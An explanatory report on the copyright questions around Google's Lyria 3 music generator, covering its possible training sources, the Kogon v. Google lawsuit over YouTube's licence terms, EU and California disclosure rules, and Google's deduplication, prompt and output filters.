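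To verify this ground, an outsider would need a list of the training recordings and the accounts that uploaded them. The musicians might obtain one if their case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The list would show whose songs Google used, but a court would still have to decide whether the licence allowed it.

### Partner agreements

YouTube has contracts with record labels, music publishers and distributors, and Google told the court that YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. But a contract that lets YouTube play a song does not necessarily let Google train a model on it. A claim based on contracts could cover label catalogues if the labels' contracts include training, as well as stock music or recordings that Google commissioned.

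Google has not named a partner whose music it used for Lyria 3. News reports give a partial history of its dealings with the labels:

- **August 2023:** Universal Music Group was in talks with Google about a tool for making AI songs with its artists' voices or lyrics, according to Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times. Copyright holders would receive payment, and artists would take part only if they opted in.
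- **January 2024:** Billboard reported that Google had trained a model on a large set of music, including copyrighted major-label recordings, and only then shown it to rights holders. RightsTech's *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024) reproduces this part of the report.
- **June 2024:** YouTube was in talks with Sony, Universal and Warner about licensing music for AI tools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube in talks with Sony, Universal, Warner to license music*. OODA Loop, summarising the Financial Times, adds that YouTube hoped to sign up "dozens" of artists for a new song generator, after only ten had joined the Dream Track test.
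- **October 2025:** Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told investors that a renewed deal with YouTube had secured "really important guardrails and protection" for artists and writers around generative AI content.

Billboard's report is the most direct evidence that a Google music model was trained on major-label recordings. Loevy & Loevy, the musicians' lawyers, write in the complaint that the report relied on four sources with direct knowledge of the label negotiations. But the sources were anonymous and described a model that existed at least two years before Lyria 3. Google could have since signed agreements covering the recordings or trained later models on different music.

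Grainge's word "guardrails" sounds more like a limit on what YouTube may do than a licence to train, but the protection could also concern AI imitations of Universal's artists that other people upload. His remark doesn't show that Universal licensed its catalogue for Lyria 3, or that it refused to.

The complaint also alleges that Google trained on the reference recordings that rights holders supply for Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of their music. It puts the number of recordings at more than 50 million. The musicians make this allegation "on information and belief", and the fact that Google had the recordings available is not evidence that it trained on them.

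The complaint, citing a 2024 Business Insider report, alleges that Google shelved an internal music tool called Orca because of copyright and legal concerns. If this is accurate, Google was willing to hold back at least one music product over rights, though it had already built it.

Independent musicians usually have no negotiated contract with YouTube, so those who upload directly must accept its standard terms or stay off the platform. Labels can bargain over AI when their contracts come up for renewal. Complete Music Update contrasts Google's legal argument about the standard terms with its earlier promise to "embrace AI responsibly together with our music partners".

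The contracts would be the best proof of this claim, especially any clauses on AI training and the dates they took effect. Labels and publishers could also publicly confirm what they licensed without revealing the price.

### Applicable law

The third ground is the broadest because it does not depend on anyone's agreement. In the United States, it could mean fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In the European Union, it could mean the exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Rights holders can opt out of the exception that covers commercial use. It could also mean recordings whose copyright has expired.

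Google has not said which law it means or where it trained the model, and the country could matter a great deal. In 2023, Google asked the Australian government for a new fair use exception that would let AI systems train on copyrighted material, according to Fortune. Google may have asked because it did not think Australian law clearly allowed such training.

The Next Web reports that a Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 over memorised works and infringing outputs, and asserted jurisdiction over training done outside the EU. The ruling doesn't decide whether Google's training was lawful, but it suggests that "applicable law" may include the law of countries where people use a model, even if it was trained elsewhere.

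Disclosure alone isn't enough to verify this ground. A court would need to know what Google copied, how it obtained the copies and what it did with them, and then apply the law of a particular country. Including this ground also makes the whole statement hard to disprove, because if a court decided that YouTube's terms did not cover training, Google could still argue that the training was fair use.

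### What did Google's earlier models train on?

Google's researchers have published more about the training data of their earlier music models. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that MusicLM later used to connect music with text. The researchers started with 50 million "internet music videos" and took a 30-second clip from each, beginning 30 seconds in. They discarded any clip that was less than half music, which left about 44 million. For the text, they used video titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and the titles of 171 million playlists.

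Agostinelli and colleagues trained the main parts of MusicLM on five million clips whose source they don't identify. They trained two supporting components on a separate public dataset, the Free Music Archive.

| Model | What it does | Clips | Total audio | Average clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan (2022) | Matches music with text | about 44 million | nearly 370,000 hours | 30 seconds |
| MusicLM (2023) | Generates music from text | 5 million | 280,000 hours | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
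| Magenta RealTime (2025) | Generates live music | not given | about 190,000 hours | not given |

The first paragraph of the musicians' complaint runs the first two rows together. It alleges that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music", taking the number of clips from MuLan and the number of hours from MusicLM. The arithmetic shows that these figures don't describe a single dataset:

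- **MuLan:** 44,000,000 clips × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 367,000 hours
- **MusicLM:** 280,000 hours × 3,600 ÷ 5,000,000 clips = about 202 seconds per clip
- **The combined figure:** 280,000 hours × 3,600 ÷ 44,000,000 clips = about 23 seconds per clip

Neither project used clips averaging 23 seconds. Three paragraphs later, the complaint describes the two datasets separately and correctly. Together, the datasets would total 49 million clips and about 647,000 hours if no recording appeared in both, but the papers do not show whether any did.

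Neither dataset is evidence of what Google trained Lyria 3 on. Google built MuLan and MusicLM as research systems three to four years earlier, and MuLan does not generate music. Google also trained Lyria 3 differently, on captioned audio. It may have reused the old recordings, as the complaint alleges, or assembled a new collection under stricter rules for a commercial product.

The papers show that Google could gather music on this scale and that its researchers were willing to use internet videos for published work. This makes the musicians' theory plausible, but it doesn't establish whether Google used any particular songwriter's songs.

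Google also had another source of music. According to *Live Music Models*, the Lyria Team trained Magenta RealTime on around 190,000 hours of "primarily instrumental stock music" from various providers. Companies license stock music for use in videos, advertisements and similar productions. The collection was about two-thirds the size of MusicLM's.

The musicians argue that the contrast between Magenta RealTime and Lyria 3 shows how much Google gained from copyrighted songs. Magenta RealTime mostly makes instrumentals, while Lyria 3 produces realistic singing in many genres. But the models also differ in design and purpose, which weakens the comparison. Magenta RealTime has to generate music faster than the music plays, and is small enough to run on a user's computer. Stock music is usually copyrighted too, so the relevant difference is whether Google had a licence for the music it used.

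Lyria 3's training data must have included a substantial amount of singing, because a model can hardly learn to sing lyrics in eight languages from mostly instrumental music. Google could have licensed those recordings, taken them from YouTube, or done both.

### Does the EU require a training-data summary?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content. One aim is to help people exercise their rights, including copyright, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, before Lyria 3 existed, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

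It probably does not apply to Lyria. The first test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train the model and the model can generate language, images or video. Google has not published how many operations it used to train Lyria, but sung lyrics count as language.

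A model that passes this test is still exempt if it can do only a narrow range of tasks well. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, specifically to generate music from text prompts that include lyrics. Such a model is not general-purpose if that is all it can do competently. This description closely fits Lyria 3 Pro.

Some doubt remains because the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each model needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Google could cite Lyria's speech and written lyrics as evidence of a wider range of abilities, but both mainly serve the music, and Google has no incentive to make that argument.

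Google does not appear to have voluntarily published a summary for Lyria. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, had listed 80 summaries by early December 2026, including Google's for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. It also lists 46 models that, in the researchers' preliminary view, need a summary but lack one. Those 46 include Veo 3.1 but not Lyria.

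A summary might not have revealed much anyway. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, follows the official form, on which providers report the amount of audio in one of three bands: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, or more than 1 million. The training audio for MuLan, MusicLM and Magenta RealTime would all fall in the middle band.

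Two other questions on the form would be more useful to musicians. Providers must state whether they licensed data commercially from rights holders, and whether they used data from people's interactions with their other services. Google's answers for Lyria would give at least a rough idea of how it relied on partner agreements and terms of service.

But Google's answers for Gemini are very general. Google writes that it trains on data from users of "Google products and services" and gives chats with the Gemini app as an example. It doesn't mention YouTube, although it had confirmed to CNBC that it trained Gemini on YouTube uploads. A Lyria summary written the same way could leave the main question unanswered.

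Google is not unusual in this. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, even though the form asks for them.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 applies more clearly than the EU rule, which is limited to general-purpose models. It covers anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use by Californians, including one that generates audio. The law firm Goodwin (2025) names Google among the developers the law would obviously affect.

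Developers had to publish information about their training data by 1 January 2026 and must do so for each later release, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The required details include the datasets' sources, the types of content and any modifications. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. Google's rights statement omits these facts.

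Google does not appear to have published such a document for Lyria 3, Lyria 3 Pro or Lyria 3.5. The model card would be a poor substitute because its phrase "audio data" does not identify a source or an owner.

Even a document that met the law's requirements could be brief. Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, points out that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and provides no compliance mechanism. Google could perhaps comply by naming broad categories, such as licensed recordings and user uploads, without identifying individual songs.

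## Does a YouTube upload license the music for AI training?

No court appears to have decided whether uploading a song to YouTube allows Google to train a music model on it. The question is now before a federal court in Chicago in *Kogon v. Google*, which a group of independent musicians filed on 6 March 2026. Google argues that the musicians gave it permission when they accepted YouTube's terms of service. The musicians reply that the terms cover running YouTube, not training a product that competes with them.

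In March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that Judge Sunil R. Harjani had been assigned *Kogon v. Google*. On 8 June, Google asked him to dismiss the case, and the musicians opposed the request on 29 June. Harjani still had the case at the end of August, and no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December, so the musicians' allegations remain untested.

### Who is suing, and for whom?

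The plaintiffs are ten musicians and a company that releases one band's music. David Woulard is a Chicago firefighter who sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound. Stan and James Burjek, a father and son, record folk rock at their home studio in Shorewood, Illinois. Four others make up the Chicago band Directrix, and Michael Mell is a songwriter and producer in Atlanta.

Sam Kogon, a New York singer, and Magnus Fiennes, a Los Angeles composer, earn part of their income from film and television. Fiennes has written more than 240 hours of music, including the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*.

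Music for advertisements, podcasts and social media videos is central to the musicians' account of the harm. Their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, argue that 30 seconds is the standard length for such music, so even the 30-second tracks from the first version of Lyria 3 could replace music that a company would otherwise license. Lyria 3 Pro came out 19 days after they filed the complaint, but it would still fall within the case because the proposed classes cover all of Google's "generative music systems" up to the final judgment.

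The musicians want to represent independent artists across the United States, a group they define to include small labels and the heirs of dead musicians. They propose 15 classes and subclasses, with separate ones for recordings, lyrics, compositions and the Illinois claims. The main class would cover artists with a registered copyright in a recording made since 15 February 1972 that Google used to develop its music systems. Harjani would have to approve a class before other artists' claims could be decided in the case.

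The class definitions exclude music that Google used under a written agreement that "expressly authorized" AI training. An artist who accepted only YouTube's general terms would stay in the class, since those terms grant a general licence. The musicians have therefore built into the definitions their position that this licence does not cover AI training. If Harjani reads the licence as Google does, that reading would hurt the claims of anyone who uploaded music under the same terms, not just the named plaintiffs.

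### What do the musicians allege?

The complaint contains 16 counts:

| Counts | Type of claim | What the musicians allege |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Direct copyright infringement | Google copied their recordings, lyrics and compositions for training, and gave contractors copies of the recordings |
| 5 | Removal of copyright management information (CMI) | Google's processing stripped out artist names, titles and recording codes |
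| 6 | Circumvention | Google or its suppliers broke the encryption on services such as Spotify and Apple Music to get recordings |
| 7 | False CMI | ProducerAI names its user as the creator of songs that contain the musicians' material |
| 8–9 | Contributory and vicarious infringement | Google is responsible when its users make and share infringing songs |
| 10–11 | False endorsement and false advertising | Listeners may think that artists named in prompts approved the results, and Google misled customers about its sources |
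| 12 | Illinois biometric privacy | Google extracted voiceprints without written consent |
| 13–16 | Other Illinois claims | Google exploited the musicians' voices, misled buyers and profited unfairly |

The false advertising count concerns Google's statement that it trains only on music it has "a right to use". The musicians want damages, a share of Google's profits and an order to stop the alleged infringement. They also ask for $1,000 for each negligent violation of the Illinois biometric law and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

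### How does Google's licence argument work?

Google puts the licence first in its motion. The argument has five steps:

1. The musicians chose to put their songs on YouTube, so they accepted its terms of service.
2. The terms grant a licence to YouTube and its "Affiliates", the other companies in the Alphabet group, including Google.
3. The licence allows these companies to reproduce the music and prepare derivative works in connection with their business.
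4. A copyright owner who has licensed a use cannot sue over it.
5. The court can read the terms now, without waiting for evidence, because the complaint refers to them.

The fourth step is uncontroversial if the use falls within the licence. Google supports the fifth with a rule that stops plaintiffs from avoiding dismissal by omitting a document that defeats their case.

The licence argument is the most important part of the motion because it is the only defence Google develops against the claim that it copied registered works for training. Six of the eleven plaintiffs have registered works: Kogon, Woulard, his band's company, the two Burjeks and Fiennes. Google's other arguments concern unregistered songs, the model's outputs, and claims under other laws.

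Google cites two decisions in which courts relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, *Enhanced Athlete v. Google* (2020) and *Business Casual v. YouTube* (2022). In the second, the court applied the same licence language to a copyright claim. Both decisions support the view that the licence is valid and that a judge can apply it early in a case. But they came before Google announced the first Lyria, so neither court considered whether the licence covers training a music generator.

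### Which words would cover AI training?

Google mainly quotes the 2019 version of the terms and argues that two older versions were much the same:

| Version | What it lets YouTube do | Connection required |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | "use … the User Submissions" | "in connection with … YouTube's (and its … affiliates') business" |
| 2012 | "use … the Content" | "in connection with … YouTube's (and its … affiliates') business" |
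| 2019 | Use the content, including to "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works" | The service, and the business of YouTube and its affiliates |

The complaint also cites terms dated December 2023. Google says the 2019 or current terms apply to everyone because the older versions bound users to later revisions.

None of the quoted clauses mentions AI training. The permitted acts are broad enough to include it, since training involves copying and the licence allows YouTube to "reproduce" the music. The dispute is therefore about the purpose of the copying.

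The musicians and Google rely on different parts of the wording in the last column. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), the musicians argue that the terms permit use "in connection with the service", not the training of "a competing generator". Google relies on the words about business. Its quotations from the 2008 and 2012 terms have an ellipsis just before those words, where a reference to the service would normally appear.

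The word "affiliates" is a problem for the musicians' reading. If YouTube could use the music only to run YouTube, the terms would hardly need to mention the business of other Alphabet companies. Courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. Google has also sold AI products for years, so it can plausibly describe Lyria as part of its business.

Google's reading is hard to limit, however. If any business of any affiliate is enough, the reference to the service adds nothing either. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, could then use an uploaded song in its advertisements without paying the musician. A court may doubt that musicians agreed to this when they posted a video. The 2019 clause also gives an example of a permitted purpose, promoting and redistributing the service, that fits hosting and advertising better than building a new product. But the example follows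 the word "including", so it does not rule out other purposes.

Dream Track uses Lyria 3 to make soundtracks for YouTube Shorts, so training a model for that feature is arguably connected with YouTube even on the narrow reading. Selling songs to a game company through Vertex AI has no such connection. Google may have trained the same model for both purposes, and the quoted clauses don't explain how to treat a copy made for both.

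Both readings are reasonable, which probably helps the musicians at this stage. Judges often decline to dismiss a case when the contract is ambiguous, because evidence about what the parties meant could settle the question. They may also interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. Google can win now only if Harjani finds that the words clearly cover training.

### Who uploaded the songs?

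Even a licence that covers AI training binds only people who agreed to it, or whose representatives agreed on their behalf. Google writes that the musicians uploaded their audio files "directly", but the paragraphs it cites from the complaint don't establish this:

| Plaintiffs | Releases or productions named in the complaint | What the complaint says about YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Kogon | 2015 to 2025 | YouTube is one of the services that carry his music |
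| Woulard and Attack the Sound | Since 2019 | YouTube is one of the services that carry the band's music |
| The Burjeks | Since 2023 | YouTube is one of the services that carry their music |
| Directrix | 2023 to 2025 | The band uses a distributor, EmuBands, to reach YouTube and other services |
| Fiennes | 2007 to 2024 | He releases music on YouTube, which also has all 40 episodes of *Freefonix*, a children's series with songs he co-wrote |
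| Mell | 2006 and 2010 | The paragraph about his distribution lists five services but not YouTube |

The complaint later alleges that all of the plaintiffs' works are available on YouTube. But a song can get there because the musician uploads it, a distributor delivers it, a broadcaster posts a programme that contains it, or a fan posts it without permission. The person who accepted the terms may therefore not be the person who owns the song, and Directrix's use of EmuBands is the clearest example of this.

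The musicians raise this problem in their reply. MLex summarises them as saying that they did not personally upload any work, accept the version of the terms Google chose, have authority to bind every owner, or grant AI-training rights for each song. The summary could mean that they deny uploading anything, or only that their complaint never admitted it. The second is more likely, because they also argue that a declaration by Google's lawyer can't count as an admission of these facts.

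The lawyer is Andrew Schapiro, whose declaration accompanied the motion, according to Music Business Worldwide. The declaration included copies of YouTube's terms, which can prove what the terms say but not who accepted them or which songs they covered.

The uploader's authority to license the music matters because a track usually involves at least two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, which includes the lyrics. A producer who owns a recording can't necessarily license a song someone else wrote. Co-writers are less of an obstacle for Google, since US law generally lets one co-owner of a work grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent.

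YouTube keeps account records, so Google should be able to find out who uploaded each track. If Harjani lets the case continue, those records could quickly show which plaintiffs uploaded their own music and when. Google would have a much stronger argument against these plaintiffs than against those whose distributors delivered the music. Where a distributor delivered it, YouTube's contract with the distributor might matter more than the public terms of service.

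### Has anyone shown that Google used these songs?

The complaint does not identify any of the plaintiffs' recordings in Lyria's training data. Google calls the claim that it trained on their recordings an "unsupported hypothesis" that rests only on the songs being available on YouTube while Google was developing the model. The musicians answer that Google's datasets were so large that they must have included recordings by working musicians.

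The argument from scale is fairly good for an artist with a large catalogue but poor for a single track. Suppose Google had chosen five million recordings, the number of clips it used for MusicLM, at random from the roughly 50 million in Content ID. Any particular song would have had a 10% chance of inclusion, but an artist with 20 songs would have had an 88% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). This calculation is rough, because Google's real selection was probably not random and Lyria 3's dataset may be much larger or smaller.

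Another case suggests that courts take this gap seriously. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a California judge dismissed claims about ten of Google's AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. The judge let other claims continue and did not dismiss those about Gemini. In *Kogon*, Google criticises the lack of evidence but does not make it a separate ground for dismissing the direct copying claims. This may be because only Google knows what it trained on, and a judge might respond by ordering it to disclose the data.

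### No infringing song

The musicians also don't identify a Lyria song that copies one of theirs. This barely weakens the claim that Google copied their music during training, because that copying would have happened whether or not the model later reproduced the music. It is a serious weakness in their claims about Lyria's output.

US law makes the recording claims especially difficult. The copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so it does not stop someone from making a new recording that imitates them. If Lyria generated a singer who sounded just like Woulard, the output would infringe the copyright in his recordings only if it reproduced audio from them. A copied melody or lyric could still infringe the copyright in the composition.

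The claims about copyright management information have the same gap. Google argues that the musicians have not described the information attached to each song or shown any concrete harm from its removal. It also relies on court decisions that require the altered copy to be identical to the original. By the musicians' own account, Google cut the recordings into clips and converted them into tokens, so the results were not identical copies.

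Under that last argument, oddly, the more thoroughly a company transforms a file for training, the safer it would be from a claim that it removed the owner's name. But Google could defeat the claim without this argument, because the law also requires knowledge that removing the information would help or hide infringement, and Google says the complaint contains no facts showing such knowledge.

Google argues that the false endorsement claim fails because the musicians are not famous enough for listeners to recognise their voices, and because they give no example of anyone being confused. The second argument is stronger, since the musicians could have tested Lyria by putting their own names in prompts, and the complaint includes no results from such a test.

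### Unregistered songs and broken locks

Mell and the four members of Directrix had not registered the copyrights in their listed works when they sued. The complaint says they "have filed or will promptly file" applications. Google points out that the Supreme Court requires registration, not just an application, before the owner of a US work can sue for infringement.

Google is probably right about this, but it may gain little. Musicians can register their songs and bring the claim again, and the other six plaintiffs don't have this problem. Late registration does reduce what an artist can win. For these songs, the musicians ask only for actual losses and Google's profits, not the fixed statutory damages they seek for registered ones.

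The musicians' circumvention claim is one of their most speculative. They allege that Google, or companies that supplied it with data, used tools to break the encryption on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal, Amazon Music and Deezer, but they name no tool or supplier. Google responds that it didn't need to break any encryption because the musicians had put their songs on YouTube.

A similar claim did better against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California judge refused in October to dismiss a case in which video makers accuse the company of scraping millions of YouTube videos. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had got around some of YouTube's protections. The ruling gives the musicians limited help because Google runs YouTube, whereas ByteDance was an outsider.

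If the musicians could prove the allegation, however, it would also damage Google's licence argument, because a licence for files uploaded to YouTube would not obviously cover copies that Google took from Spotify.

### How does *Cox v. Sony* affect the case?

The Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026, the day Google released Lyria 3 Pro. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its customers' piracy. As Google quotes the decision, a company is responsible for its users' infringement only if it "induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored to that infringement".

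The musicians filed their complaint 19 days before *Cox* was decided. They based the contributory claim on Google's knowledge that its filters were "not foolproof" and on the help its tools gave users. Under *Cox*, knowing that some users will infringe is not enough for contributory liability. Google argues that the musicians don't allege that it encouraged anyone to make infringing songs or designed Lyria for that purpose.

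The musicians could ask to amend this claim, but the facts in the complaint fit the new test poorly. Lyria can make an unlimited variety of songs that copy no one, and Google tells users that the model is not for mimicking artists. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) shows that Google had already changed its defence in another copyright case brought by textbook publishers to rely on the ruling.

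*Cox* has less effect on the rest of the case because it concerns a company's responsibility for what its users do, and the musicians' main claim is that Google itself copied their songs. It also applies imperfectly to Lyria's outputs, since an internet provider carries files that its customers choose, while Lyria produces the audio. If a Lyria song copied a protected melody, the musicians could argue that Google, and not just the user, had made the copy. They make a version of this argument for compositions but give no example.

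Vicarious infringement instead depends on whether Google could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Google says that controlling its own servers is not the same as controlling its users. That defence is weaker for Google, which generates the songs and filters the prompts, than it would be for an internet provider, but a vicarious infringement claim still requires an infringing song.

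### Are voices covered by the licence?

The seven musicians who live in Illinois also sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's voiceprint. They allege that Google could not have built Lyria's realistic vocals without measuring the features that make each voice recognisable.

In a footnote, Google accepts that this claim "falls outside the scope of the license", because the act requires a written release for collecting voiceprints, separate from acceptance of YouTube's terms. But Google argues elsewhere in the motion that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois claim, since the claim would take back rights that the musicians had already licensed. This reasoning relies on the licence, so it would be weaker if Harjani decided that the licence did not cover training.

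Google mainly argues that it never collected voiceprints. It says a voiceprint must be able to identify a person, and that learning how singers sound in general does not require a record of each one. Harjani accepted similar reasoning in *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024). He dismissed a claim that software had scanned people's faces by creating a unique code for each photo, because the code might represent the whole picture and not the face.

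The musicians cite ProducerAI's privacy notice, which says that Google's models may extract a "biometric voiceprint" from a vocal recording. Google replies that the notice applies to recordings users upload to ProducerAI, not to training data. Google seems to be right, although the notice does show that some of Google's music software can process voices this way.

Google also argues that the musicians found no voiceprints in Magenta RealTime, even though anyone can inspect it. This is weak evidence about Lyria 3, because Magenta RealTime was trained mainly on instrumentals and would contain few traces of singers' voices.

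### What if Google has to argue fair use?

Google does not argue in its motion that training Lyria was fair use. It probably left that argument for later because fair use depends on facts, such as the effect on the market for the original songs, while the court can read a licence immediately. A win on the licence would leave the fair use question unanswered, and a loss would make it the main issue.

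US courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies sued by authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market, but warned that flooding a market with competing works could lead to a different result.

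Music publishers' dispute with Anthropic over song lyrics has been harder to predict. In October 2026, Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that a California judge seemed open to Anthropic's defence. Later that month, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that the judge had called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". In November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

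None of these decisions binds Harjani, but they suggest what each side would argue. Google could say that it obtained its copies lawfully, through its own platform, unlike a company that downloaded pirated books. The musicians could say that Lyria makes the same kind of product as the works it learned from and sells it to the same customers. In their complaint, they already compare Lyria with a general language model and describe Lyria as "purpose-built" to produce finished music. This market argument is probably their best answer to fair use, but they would need evidence of lost work or lower fees, which the complaint does not yet provide.

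### Would the Munich ruling against Suno apply to Google?

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, brought the case that Suno lost in Munich in July. The court's claim to authority over training outside the EU matters most for Google, which offers Lyria in Germany and supports German lyrics. But GEMA's case was about particular works that Suno's model had memorised or reproduced. Anyone suing Google would need similar evidence, which the *Kogon* complaint lacks.

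Google could also rely on the licence that uploaders grant under YouTube's terms, a defence Suno would not have. That defence might be less useful in Germany, because songwriters who join GEMA generally assign it important rights in their compositions. A member who uploads a song may no longer be able to license all of those rights to YouTube. Google would then have to show that its agreements with GEMA covered AI training, or that German law allowed the training without permission.

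## How does Google guard against copying and mark the output?

Google tries to prevent copying when it prepares the training data, when a user sends a prompt, and when the model has finished a song. It then hides a SynthID watermark in every track so that people can check whether Google's AI made it. Google does not appear to have published how often any of these measures fails.

### Removing duplicates before training

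Memorisation happens when a model learns particular recordings so closely that it can reproduce them. Google's first defence against this is deduplication, which the Lyria 3 model card lists.

Duplicates make memorisation likelier because training minimises an average error. If recording i appears nᵢ times among N training examples, and the model's error on it is Lᵢ, the average is:

L = (1/N) Σ nᵢ Lᵢ

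A song that appears 200 times in the training data counts 200 times as much as a song that appears once, so learning it in detail reduces the model's training error far more. Popular music has many such repeats, because the same hit appears on albums and compilations, and as remasters and fan uploads.

Deleting only identical files would miss most duplicate recordings, since a remaster or a quieter upload is a different file. For *Stable Audio Open* (2024), Stability AI used CLAP, the similarity model, to find very similar recordings. Google has not disclosed its own method or how much audio it removed.

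*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that latent diffusion models for audio memorise more as their training sets get smaller. Lyria 3 probably had a very large training set, which would help limit memorisation.

Google DeepMind also had specialists from outside the development team look for weaknesses in the model. The card gives no results from this work, and it is unclear whether they tried to make Lyria reproduce existing songs.

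### Prompts that name an artist

The treatment of artists' names depends on where people use the model:

| Service | What happens to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Gemini treats the name as "broad creative inspiration" and aims for a similar style or mood |
| Gemini API | Safety filters block requests for a particular artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics |
| Artlist, which offers Lyria 3 to its own customers | Any artist's name or song title blocks the request |

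The API's block, which The Next Web described as a guardrail of Lyria 3.5, was already listed in Google's guide to Lyria 3 Pro by June.

The app and the API may follow the same policy, since asking for a song in a singer's style is different from asking for the singer's voice. But the two are hard to separate, because the voice is often the most recognisable part of the style. Artlist avoids the problem by rejecting every name and telling users to describe the music instead. For example, its help page replaces "in the style of Taylor Swift" with a description of country-pop, acoustic guitar and airy vocals. Google's prompt rewriter could make such substitutions automatically, but Google has not said whether it does.

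In their complaint, Loevy & Loevy object that Google's systems accept artists' names and use them to influence the output. Google's description is close to this, because a name that leads to a similar style has influenced the song. The lawyers also cite Dream Track's menu of artists as proof that Google treats artists' identities as a product feature, but this is weaker evidence about Lyria 3 because those artists had agreed to take part.

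A model can still imitate an artist whose name is blocked. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how song generators represent artists, cites anecdotal evidence that descriptive tags alone can reproduce an artist's stylistic habits.

### Comparing finished songs with existing music

A filter on prompts can't stop a model from copying a song that nobody asked for, so Google also uses filters to "check outputs against existing content", according to its March launch post. It has not said which catalogue it checks against, how close a match has to be, or what happens to a song that matches. YouTube's Content ID would be an obvious choice, but Google has not confirmed that Lyria uses it.

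Software usually recognises a recording by its audio fingerprint. It finds the strongest frequencies at each moment, turns their pattern into short codes, and searches a catalogue for a recording with the same codes in the same order. This works even if the copy is noisy or compressed, but it generally fails to match a new performance of the same song.

To find a new performance of an old song, software has to ignore the key, tempo and instruments and concentrate on the melody. One approach uses a neural network to turn each song into a list of numbers, then measures how similar two lists are:

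similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists. The numerator multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for their size. A value of 1 means the lists have the same proportions, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The operator chooses how high the value must be to count as a match.

| What matches | What it suggests |
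|---|---|
| Recording | The new track contains audio from the old one |
| Melody or lyrics | The new track may copy the composition, even if every sound in it is new |
| Style | The tracks share a genre, rhythm or kind of production, as thousands of unrelated songs do |
| Voice | The singer sounds like a particular person, though the song may be original |

A fingerprint match is the strongest evidence of copying, but fingerprints are probably the least useful check for Lyria, which generates new audio rather than pasting in old recordings. A famous chorus sung by an invented voice could pass a fingerprint check. A melody filter would catch more copies but also flag songs that share a short phrase by chance, and a style filter would block most of a genre.

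Google's remaining protection against copying is a set of use policies that forbid infringement. According to the complaint, Google can log prompts and suspend accounts, so it can enforce these policies. How often it does so is unknown.

Google admitted in February that its approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report songs that violate their rights. (It has since cited the filters in court as evidence that it did not intend to help infringement.) Loevy & Loevy respond that a reporting system shifts the work of finding copies to musicians. This is a fair criticism, because songwriters can report only the songs they happen to hear.

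### Has anyone tested whether Lyria 3 copies songs?

Neither Google nor outside researchers appear to have published a controlled test of whether Lyria 3 reproduces songs or imitates voices, but two news sites have reported informal tests.

A journalist at Digital Today had Gemini analyse Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE." and then asked for a version in a different key. The result had a repeated low piano line that the journalist thought anyone would connect with the original, but the rapper's voice was different. This fits Google's claim that the model borrows a style and not a voice. Gemini had based its analysis on public sources such as Wikipedia, so a written description may have been enough to produce the resemblance. But this was one listener's opinion of one song, and the prompt asked for something close to the original.

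For the other test, Tech-ish's *We Made Songs With Gemini. They Came Back With Stock Music Watermarks* (2026) reports that five separate songs contained the spoken line "Purchase your track today", which had nothing to do with the prompts. Stock music libraries put sales messages like this over free previews to stop people from using the music without paying.

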